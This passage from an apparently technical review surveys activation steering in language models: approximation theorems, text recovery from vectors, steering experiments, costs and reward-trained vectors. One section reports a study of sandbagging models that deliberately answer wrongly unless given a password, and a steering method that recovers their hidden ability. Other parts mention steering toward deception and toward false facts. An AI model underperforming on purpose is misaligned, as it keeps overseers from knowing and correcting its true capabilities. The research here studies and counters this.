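The theoretical result closest to steering is in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024). The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer and random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the layer is wide enough and has well-chosen biases. A bias is a constant that a network adds at some point in its computation, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias.

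The proof starts from the classical theorems, which guarantee that some small network computes the function. A large enough random layer will almost certainly contain units that closely match that network. Very low biases turn off all the other units, so only the matching ones remain active. The required widths are so large that Williams and colleagues present the theorem as an existence result, not as a guide to how large a network must be.

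In practice, much smaller networks were enough for simple tasks. Williams and colleagues used one network with 32,000 hidden units and random weights, and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image-recognition tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits and items of clothing. On most tasks, the network did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, though it had only 32,000 trained numbers per task instead of about 25 million.

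A steering vector has less freedom than this. The hidden units in a transformer's MLP usually outnumber the entries in an activation, so the vector cannot set each unit's bias independently and can only shift the biases in combinations that the MLP's weights allow. The network's width is also fixed, whereas the theorem allows as many units as necessary.

Prompts can be universal as well. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with the right weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given a suitable prefix. Each vector in the prefix stores one sample input and the function's value there. For a new input $x$, the head returns an average of the stored values that gives more weight to nearby samples:

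$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \langle x,\, p_k\rangle} f(p_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \langle x,\, p_k\rangle}}.$$

Here $p_k$ are the sample inputs, $N$ is the length of the prefix, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the nearest samples. The head again looks up values in a table, but now interpolates between the entries.

The table can be very long. For an eight-dimensional sphere, the lowest dimension the theorem covers, the length that guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-378}$. Halving the allowed error multiplies this length by more than $10^{113}$. This is only an upper bound, so a shorter prefix might be enough. Petrov and colleagues also say that the weights they assume are very unlikely to arise from training on real data.

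Hsu and Lai (2026) showed in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that special weights are unnecessary. They proved a similar theorem for a single attention layer with random, untrained weights, though this requires some combination of longer prompts, larger vectors and a wider network. An untrained network has no knowledge to elicit, so everything specific to the function must come from the prompt. The elicitation limit is therefore not a general law of neural networks, but the theorem is only weak evidence about what one vector of ordinary size can do to a trained language model.

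### Text from a single vector

Experiments on text recovery do use trained language models and single vectors. Subramani and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 256 sentences, each with its own vector. In his retrospective, Subramani groups the results by where they added the vector. The scores measure overlap with the original text, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Where the vector went in | At every position | At the first position only |
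|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before the first layer | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Just before the output scores | 6.7 | – |

The last row follows from the fixed-vector argument. A vector added just before the output has no later layers to respond to it, so it raises and lowers the scores of the same tokens by the same amounts at every position. But a sentence needs different tokens at different positions. If the vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers can turn it into a sequence.

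The model's knowledge of English supplied part of each sentence. Subramani's earlier work on LSTMs had included sequences of random tokens to separate this knowledge from what the vector held. The largest LSTM reproduced these sequences nearly perfectly up to a length of 28 tokens, or about 400 bits of information.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger result in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They placed the vector before the text instead of adding it to an activation, and optimised it until the frozen model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. With a single vector, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books. It did equally well on fan fiction published after the model's release, so it was not relying on memorised text. It also reproduced up to 792 tokens of random words.

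By their measure, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. That is around 600 bytes, a third of the storage estimate for one vector. It would still be enough to hold the answers to about 2,400 four-option questions.

A vector can carry content that the target model lacks. It can make a model produce 792 tokens of particular random words, which no prompt short of the text itself would do. How much text can be recovered also depends on the target model, which supports the capacity limit. Among models with about a billion weights, the longest recoverable text ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, even where the vectors had the same theoretical capacity. Newer models generally made better use of the vectors.

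But reciting a text is much easier than answering questions with it. To recite the text, the model starts from the vector and produces the same tokens in the same order every time. To answer a question, it would have to find the relevant part of the vector. Kuratov and colleagues leave to future research whether their vectors are useful for other tasks.

### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering can put a model into states that no prompt can, so a steering vector is not always a shortcut to some prompt. At a given layer, each prompt leads to one point in the space of activations for its last token. Prompts are strings of tokens, so there are only countably many of them, and the points they lead to leave gaps everywhere in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points will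 almost surely move it to a point that no prompt leads to.

To prove this, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. For common transformers, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They find weights for which the distance is not zero, so the two activations almost surely differ. The result holds for random vectors, and for differences in means with at least two texts on each side. An adversary could choose a vector that makes the steered activation exactly match another prompt's at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next token.

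They also ran an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, using three models with up to about a billion weights. It recovered the prompt exactly from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time when the activations were steered.

So a search over prompts cannot cover everything that steering might do, which fits Turner and colleagues' guess that a vector could combine abilities no prompt combines. But reaching a new state does not by itself give a model new knowledge. The theorem also covers random vectors, which put a model into states that no prompt reaches but contain no information about medicine.

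The theorem also concerns exact states, and two different states can lead to the same text. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt can produce a state close to a steered one. Their proof does not cover the rounding in real computers, although experiments on a model with weights rounded to four bits gave similar results. They cite the theorem against Bigelow and colleagues, who treat steering and examples in the prompt as equivalent. But Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes the probabilities of answers, which can match even when the internal states differ.

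### Why the results are compatible

The theorems for and against a limit make different assumptions about the network. In their 2023 experiments, Petrov and colleagues used small trained transformers with fixed weights, whose attention patterns suited the tasks they had learned. For their 2024 theorem, they chose the weights themselves and included an attention head that reads tables. Such a head can approximate a new function without a new attention pattern, so the theorem does not contradict the failures at sorting and counting. Williams and colleagues, and Hsu and Lai, used random weights instead of well-chosen ones, but they needed wide layers or resource-intensive prompts to compensate.

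The results also differ in where the vector comes from. An existence proof starts from the desired function and shows that some vector, prefix or set of biases achieves it. The difference-in-means method computes a vector from two sets of texts, without checking whether the steered model gives correct answers.

Averaging also shrinks anything specific to one text, such as the link between Gaucher disease and its missing enzyme. Suppose that only one of the 1,000 medical texts behind a vector mentions it. If $s$ is what the texts have in common and $u$ is the part specific to that one text, then, leaving out the other texts' specific parts,

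$$v = s + \frac{u}{1000}.$$

To restore $u$ to full strength, the researcher would have to multiply the vector by 1,000. That would also add $1000\,s$, a push towards medicine in general that would ruin the output long before the enzyme component $u$ had any effect.

Optimisation, by contrast, can add information to a vector. Kuratov and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a vector to reduce the errors in the model's predictions of the desired text, so information about the text accumulated in it. Similarly, the information in Williams and colleagues' biases came from labelled images, and the partial rule in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment came from worked examples. Training a vector on rewards also provides feedback on its results, though a reward carries much less information than a full text. The fixed-vector argument does not apply to signals that a stronger model computes for each question.

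The contrast is clearest in two experiments on models of similar size. An optimised vector made an 8B model recite 792 tokens of random words, while the vectors that Jumle recorded from a 9B model's own activations rarely let that model use even a dog's name.

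## Experiments with vectors taken from the model's own activations

Most of what researchers want from a self-derived vector is easier than recalling the name of a dog. The widest survey of what such vectors can do comes from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, the study of 50 behaviours that also goes by the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*

### Fifty behaviours in one model

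For each behaviour, Bas and Novak took five prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combined each with 20 questions. They ran these through Llama 3.1 8B, computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at layer 15, and added it at that layer while the model answered questions. For comparison, they put the plain instruction "You are [description]" before the question. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and separately for coherence and relevance.

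| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for formatting, the remaining category, varied widely. Steering produced double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Steering also lowered coherence to an average of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompts, and relevance to 44.0, about half the prompted level. The score of 90.8 for personality therefore measures how obvious the trait was, not the quality of the answer.

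Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't inject facts, such as Curie's discovery of radium. Their experiment didn't test the claim about facts. The prompt gave the model only a role and a question, so any facts in the prompted answers came from the model's own weights. A test would have needed a public figure the model had never read about. The judge also scored resemblance to the person, not factual accuracy, so differences in voice or coherence may explain part of the gap between prompting and steering.

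The categories also don't divide cleanly by how much knowledge they require. Talking like a pirate, one of the persona archetypes, takes little specialist knowledge, yet steering scored 21.6 points lower than prompting in that category. A more likely explanation is the one Jumle gave for the dog's name, that a fixed average can't replace a prompt the model keeps attending to.

### Why some concepts resist steering

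Layer 15 may also have been a poor choice. Bas and Novak took it from earlier work and acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours better. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that the choice of layer can determine whether steering works for factual answers.

Billa used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. If $t_i$ is the right next token for prompt $x_i$, the concept's linear accessibility at layer $\ell$ is the share of $N$ prompts for which the right token comes out on top:

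$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{top token from } h_\ell(x_i) = t_i\big].$$

On Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this share was zero up to layer 15 for arithmetic, geography and three other kinds of question, and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Llama 3.1 8B and two other models showed the same pattern, with a share of zero in the first 70–80% of their layers. Steering worked in the same layers. A vector towards "Paris" made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France" when added at layer 22, but had no effect at layer 13.

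Layer 15 is less than halfway through Llama's 32 layers, so the public-figure vectors may have been added too early to affect factual content. The comparison with Billa's experiment is inexact, because Billa tested single-token answers and an impersonation is much longer.

At layer 5, a small neural network trained on Gemma's activations could supply the next item in a sequence, such as Thursday after Wednesday, 91% of the time. A linear probe could classify answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at early layers changed nothing. So even when a probe can find an answer in a model's activations, a steering vector may not be able to make the model produce it.

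Billa concludes from this that difference-in-means steering works where a concept lines up with the model's output step, that it fails but a non-linear method might succeed where the concept is present in some other form, and that no method can work where even the trained network finds nothing. The last claim is reasonable for vectors made by averaging, but it goes beyond the steering experiments, which used only differences in means. It also seems to conflict with the vector that Dubiński and colleagues trained to convey part of an arbitrary rule.

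The rule predicted success well. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, a concept's best accessibility score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could shift the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 0.77, but the change was typically below 0.01 for whether a number is odd or even. Some of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures, and without them it drops to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models. Scores from one model also predicted steering in another almost as well as in the model they came from. Success therefore seems to depend heavily on the concept, and changing the source model may not help when a concept is hard to steer.

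Behaviours without a single right token need another explanation. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions. The vectors often pointed in different directions, and none was clearly better than the rest. Each pair of texts gives its own difference in activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way. If one pair gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$, their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 45 degrees away from both. In a longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun covers 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and concludes that one straight direction is often too simple to describe a behaviour.

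Both of these works also found that behaviours are easier to steer when the activations with and without the trait are well separated. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between separation and steering success (−0.045). The two findings may be compatible, since Bas and Novak looked at the size of the average difference, while Braun's measure also accounts for spread. For example, two groups whose means are 2 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, overlap much less than two groups whose means are 4 apart, each with a standard deviation of 4.

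Some writing styles are harder to steer toward than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing traits on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Bullet points, formal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the easiest to produce, and rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the hardest. Rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line, while a steering vector is applied at every token. Subbiah et al. chose the layer and strength separately for each trait, which may be why capitals worked for them but often failed for Bas and Novak on the same Llama model.

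Those settings did not always have the same effect on other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues derived and tuned their vectors on general questions, such as how to make good coffee. When they used the vectors for emails and summaries, the effect was much weaker for second-person narration and headings but stronger for the style of a tweet. A vector that raises one benchmark score may therefore do little on another, even within the same model.

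### Are larger models harder to steer?

A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a test of whether steering can make a model state something false. The author had Claude, Anthropic's model, build a vector from the difference between the activations at the last word of "The caracara is a(n) owl" and of the same sentence ending in "hawk". Claude then added this vector at various strengths while Gemma 3 models answered "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the correct answer is a falcon).

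A usable strength had to be high enough to produce the answer "owl" and low enough that the model could still solve five simple programming problems. The range of usable strengths shrank as model size increased, and the larger models had none because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The same trend appeared in the three smaller models on two other questions, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet.

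The experiment used only three questions, and each vector came from a single pair of words. One commenter recommended steering at more layers, and another compared the method to medieval surgery and argued that better vectors might remain effective in larger models. A third reported that a different method, which steers through the structure of the weights, showed no clear decline between Gemma 3 models of 270 million and 12 billion weights. The post's author agreed that the method was crude and suspected that planting a specific false fact is an unusually hard case. The author attributed the trend to larger models recalling facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which makes a single intervention less likely to override them.

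Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found a similar trend for refusal. They steered the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and fitted the largest effect $y$ to the number of weights $x$, in billions:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. Because the formula has three adjustable constants for three models, its good fit is not evidence that its shape is correct. The experiment varied the layer but apparently not the steering strength, and a larger model might just need stronger steering.

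Large models can sometimes recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. When Llama 3.3 70B was steered towards body positions while explaining probability, it began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the difference between models came from size, architecture or training. They also counted only explicit restarts, which are too rare to explain the caracara results.

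In Pythia, a family of open models built for research, however, Billa found that the number of steerable concepts rose with model size, from 5 of 23 at 160 million weights to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion. Billa's vectors also pushed towards false answers, such as Paris for the capital of England, so the falsehood alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps a model must reach a certain size before it represents a concept clearly enough to steer, but beyond some larger size its other pathways to the right answer start to interfere with steering. Nobody has tested both effects in one family of models.

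If large models are harder to steer, that alone may explain why Wang and colleagues saw larger gains in smaller Llama models.

### What steering costs

Judging a gain from steering also requires knowing what the model lost. Raj measured both for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each behaviour and direction, Raj picked the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three standard benchmarks within a limit. When the limit was one percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases.

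On new questions, the effects on behaviour averaged 0.124 on a probability scale, almost the same as the 0.125 on the questions used for selection. The benchmark limits were harder to meet. With a limit of three points, 72.7% of settings kept both their behavioural effect and their benchmark scores, and raising the limit to five points increased this only to 76.8%.

Raj also compared the vectors with three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated predictions as much as the tested vectors did. All three had almost no effect on the behaviours, so the vectors' direction mattered. Claims about vectors from stronger models need the same controls, because a general disturbance to the model could also happen to raise its test score.

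Performance also fell outside the three protected benchmarks. With the limit at three points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. That figure is rough because Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

Control was also weaker in free text than in multiple choice. A judge model rated answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Steering against sycophancy lowered the models' score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08.

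### Training a model on its own steered predictions

All of these experiments evaluate a vector by what the model writes while steered, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the steered model only as a teacher. Five thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, each attempted 512 maths problems four times. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers separated the attempts that were correct within a set length from all the others, including correct ones that ran longer. The difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length 1, gave a direction $d$.

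They then made two copies of the model. The student, without steering, wrote a solution to a new problem. The teacher read the same text with its activations changed to

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert d,$$

so that $\alpha = 0.3$ means a push 30% as long as the activation itself. At every token, training moved the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. Afterwards the researchers discarded the teacher and the vector, and tested the student alone. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on four sets of competition problems.

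| Model | $\alpha$ | Original model | Steered throughout | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6 | 25.6 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4 | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 65.3 |

Steering throughout the answer ruined the two models that were steered most strongly and barely changed the other three, but all five students improved with a steered teacher. This is probably because a model steered throughout the answer keeps reading its own altered tokens, so errors can build up over thousands of tokens, while the teacher reads only text that the unsteered student wrote.

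The same vector could help when the researchers added it partway through an attempt. They cut short attempts in which the first model in the table had gone wrong or exceeded the length limit, then let the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 26.6% of the time without steering and 66.0% with it. Each continuation was limited to 12,288 tokens, so some of the gain may come from the steered model finishing sooner.

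The students do not seem to have gone beyond what the original models knew. The vector came from the models' own successes, which the paper describes as "reasoning that the model can already perform". A direction based only on the difference between shorter and longer correct attempts also improved the student, though by less. The changes to the student's predictions also look like changes of habit. Where the model was unsure, training made "perhaps" and "probably" less likely and "wait" and "actually" more likely. In final answers, it made "therefore" more likely.

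The answer checker was an outside signal, but it supplied very little information. The first model still reached 70.8% with a vector built from only 64 attempts at 16 problems. Sorting those attempts into two groups takes at most 64 bits, and choosing one of the 78 combinations of layer and strength that the researchers tried adds about six. The total, at most about 70 bits, is far too little to hold the mathematics behind a gain of 3.2 points. The training problems came without solutions, whereas a rival method gave the teacher a reference solution. That provided much more outside information, yet the student reached only 69.0%.

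The best evidence for a new ability comes from programming. On a set of 175 problems, the share that the first model solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 65.7% to 70.9%, or nine more problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 49.6% to 51.0%. But the original model's share was still rising with more attempts, from 61.7% within five to 64.1% within eight and 65.7% within 12. It might well have solved those nine problems with a few dozen more attempts, in which case the student learned to solve in fewer attempts what the original model could already solve.

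## Experiments with vectors trained on rewards, answers or a stronger model's text

Other experiments train vectors on rewards, lists of correct answers, or whole solutions that a stronger model wrote. These outside signals provide more information than an answer checker that sorts attempts. The vectors are still in the target model's own activation space, so they need no alignment map.

### Vectors trained on rewards

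Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. Each steered model wrote several solutions per maths problem. A program gave a solution a reward of 1 if it had the correct answer inside a required box, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusted the vectors to make the rewarded solutions more likely.

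A follow-up by much the same group, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, writes out the rule. Each solution $y$ to a problem $x$ counts in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the $N$ solutions to that problem:

$$a(x, y) = r(x, y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x, y_i).$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem does not change the vectors. Such rewards can reinforce only solutions that the model already sometimes finds, though it may start to find others during training.

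The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column is the gap recovered, the share of the gain from full training that the vectors achieved:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{untrained}}{\text{fully trained} - \text{untrained}}.$$

| Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full training | Gap recovered by vectors |
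|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 | 92% |

Some of these gains probably don't reflect better mathematics. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.6% on GSM8K, a much easier test, before training and 73.8% with vectors trained on it. A model that could solve almost no school-level problems would have had almost nothing to learn from, so the low initial score more likely came from failing to put answers in the box or to stop at the right place. The model in the last row of the table had already learned to follow instructions, so its 18-point gain in accuracy is a better guide to improvement in mathematics.

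Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills that the pretrained model already has. To reach this conclusion, they explicitly assume that a steering vector can only amplify what the network contains. This assumption is the elicitation limit itself, so their scores can't be evidence for it. Dubiński and colleagues' trained vector is a counterexample to the strict form of the limit, but the assumption remains plausible here because the same vectors apply to every problem and the only feedback was right or wrong. Where the vectors fell short of full training, LoRA, whose adjustments depend on the input, usually came closer, as the fixed-vector argument would predict.

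The vectors' directions also suggest that they change the model's habits. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the layer 17 vector aligned most closely with words such as "correctness" and "derive", and the layer 30 vector with "because", "therefore" and "however". At layer 2, the closest words came from programming and from lists of names. Comparing vectors with words in this way does not account for what later layers do with a vector, so the layer 2 result may mean little.

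### One word that does a third of the work

In the follow-up, Sinii and colleagues looked for the source of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without further training, the model averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks when sampling its answers. Full training raised this to 43.8%, and training vectors at every layer raised it to 42.9%, which is 97% of the gain from full training. They then trained a vector at one layer at a time. Most layers gave scores between 35% and 40%, and the last layer gave 29.4%.

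A vector added at the last layer can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, and this one mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. The researchers tested this by adding "To" to the end of every prompt and running the untrained model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and over a third of the gain from full training.

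Always choosing the most probable token, instead of sampling, also raised the untrained model from 14.3% to 24.8%. Adding "To" raised that figure by a similar amount, to about 35%. Together, these two changes closed roughly 70% of the gap between the untrained and fully trained models, without a trained vector. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, choosing the most probable token raised the average from 11.7% to 21.5%, compared with 26.4% for full training.

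The rest of the gain is harder to explain. The vector at the second-to-last layer worked mostly through that block's MLP. Besides "To", it made words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" rather than "solution", as well as symbols that begin a line of code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may stop the model from ending its answer too early. They did not determine how the vectors in the middle layers work, several of which performed better.

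### Vectors trained in a related model

The follow-up also directly compares a model's own vectors with those from related models. The base, Instruct and Math versions of Qwen2.5 share an architecture, so a vector from one fits the others without an alignment map. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors in each version and then swapped them between models. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the six benchmarks.

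| Model that received the vectors | None | Its own | From base | From Instruct | From Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 1.5B Instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 | – | 16.6 |
| 1.5B Math | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 | 16.1 | – |
| 7B base | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 | – | 34.8 |
| 7B Math | 14.3 | 42.8 | 23.4 | 15.8 | – |

With the Instruct model's vectors, the 1.5B base model gained 38% as much as with its own, and with the Math model's vectors it gained 32% as much. For the 7B base model, the shares were 36% and 74%. No model did better with a related model's vectors than with its own, even though the Math model with its own vectors was the strongest of the three at both sizes. The Math model's vectors slightly lowered the 7B Instruct model's score.

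If a vector carried the donor's mathematical ability, the Math model's vectors should have performed better at least once. They may have contained information that the recipients could not use, because further training can shift a model's directions. The result is still evidence against the idea that a stronger source makes a better vector, since these models are about as closely related as two models can be.

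Some of the transferred gain may also have had little to do with maths. Vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B seem to have helped the Instruct version mainly by making up for an unsuitable prompt template. With one template, they raised its score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With another, the Instruct version scored 11.8% unaided and 11.7% with the base model's vectors, while its own vectors raised its score to 26.1%.

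### Correct answers for a model that hides its knowledge

*Activation Flow* builds a vector from correct answers instead of rewards, which indicate only whether an attempt succeeded. The method is for models that underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging). A difference in means needs activations from a model showing the desired behaviour, which a sandbagging model does not provide.

Tan, Le and Williams-King, who developed the method, made two locked versions of each of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One version was instructed to answer incorrectly. The other was fine-tuned with LoRA to answer incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, the six locked models had an average accuracy of 0.05. Guessing would give about 0.25, and a model can score that far below chance only if it can identify the right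 answer, so the locks hid the ability without removing it, as intended.

The method needs a small set of questions with known answers, say 40. Suppose a locked model scores the options A to D at 6, 2, 4 and 3, and the right answer is B. The target scores leave the wrong options unchanged and put the right one 5 above the highest of them, giving 6, 11, 4 and 3. The algorithm then searches for one vector that, when added at the last token of each prompt, moves the scores on all 40 questions towards their targets. In each of 40 small steps, it calculates how a push in any direction would change the scores, then moves only along the five directions with the largest effect.

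From the shifted activations it derives a direction $w$ of length 1 and a value $\tau$. On new questions, it sets the activation's component along $w$ to $\tau$ at every token:

$$h' = h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w + \tau w.$$

Tan and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one that worked best on the 40 labelled questions. On 100 new questions, whose answers the labels could not have supplied, average accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.85. LoRA fine-tuning on the same 40 questions reached 0.88, and the models scored 0.92 when they were not hiding anything. On Qwen2.5 7B, steering changed 3,584 numbers, while LoRA trained about ten million.

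Fitting the labels more closely made the vector worse on new questions. A variant that used all the available directions matched nearly all its target scores, but with 40 labels it reached 0.61 on new questions and 0.92 on the labelled ones. The version with five directions scored about the same on both, at 0.85 and 0.84. Directions with a small effect on the scores are probably specific to the labelled questions, so using them amounts to memorising answers.

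For each lock, the researchers also computed the ordinary difference in means between the honest and locked conditions. The vectors built from labels were nearly perpendicular to these, with a median cosine of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same direction and a random direction gives about 0.01. Yet on three of the locks, the two kinds of vector did about equally well at the same layer. On a fine-tuned lock of Mistral 7B, the label-based vector reached 0.72, while the difference in means failed completely.

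Very different vectors can therefore bring out the same knowledge, so a specialist's vector may not add knowledge even if it points in a new direction. A useful control would be to run the same procedure on a model that never knew the answers, because any gain on new questions could not then come from bringing out existing knowledge.

### A stronger model's worked solutions

A stronger model's text contains far more information than a list of correct options. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write step-by-step solutions to questions from four reasoning benchmarks. They then built pairs of prompts in which one prompt contained solved examples with GPT-4o's reasoning and the other contained the same examples with only the final answers. The small target model processed both prompts, so the vectors came from its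 own computations on the stronger model's text.

Belitsky and colleagues added their vectors to the model's cache instead of its activations. When a transformer reads a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use when they attend to that token. The researchers averaged the differences in keys and values at the last token of each prompt. Before the model began to answer a new question, they added these averages once to the stored keys and values of one token. Every later token can attend to the changed token, much as it would to a prefix.

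The vectors made the models reason at length. The average answer from Llama 3.1 8B grew from 156 tokens to 297. Accuracy rose in 20 of 24 comparisons (six models on four benchmarks), but the average gain across all 24 was only 1.3 percentage points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. That sentence contains nothing from GPT-4o, so most of the gain from the vectors didn't require a stronger model. On GSM8K, where GPT-4o's solutions should have been most useful, steering raised accuracy by an average of less than 0.1 points.

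The vectors did better on Llama 3.1 70B. They raised its accuracy on part of MATH from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the written instruction lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, steering and the instruction each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that small models gain less because they lack the abilities that longer reasoning would use, which is a version of the capacity limit.

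Belitsky and colleagues also tested whether a vector could transfer a style of reasoning. They used sets of 20 solutions in five formats in place of GPT-4o, and steered SmolLM, a small model with 360 million weights. SmolLM adopted three common formats (numbered steps, chains of cause and effect, and analogies) in 90–95% of its answers. It managed a "strategy, then solution" format in 35%, and a format with bracketed premises and inferences in 15%, often producing an opening bracket and then carrying on as usual. They suspect that the model had seen little text in the bracketed format during pretraining.

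Even when steering produced the intended style, the content could be wrong. One question was what would happen if a meteorite made a planet rotate faster. When steered towards analogies, the model began its answer with the claim that, like Earth, planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores. This has the form of an analogy, but the physics is wrong because the expected effect is a shorter day.

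### Steering a base model along a thinking model's path

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious experiment, which trains vectors on a thinking model's text and also uses that model to determine when to apply them. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and was substantially revised for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The revised procedure has three parts.

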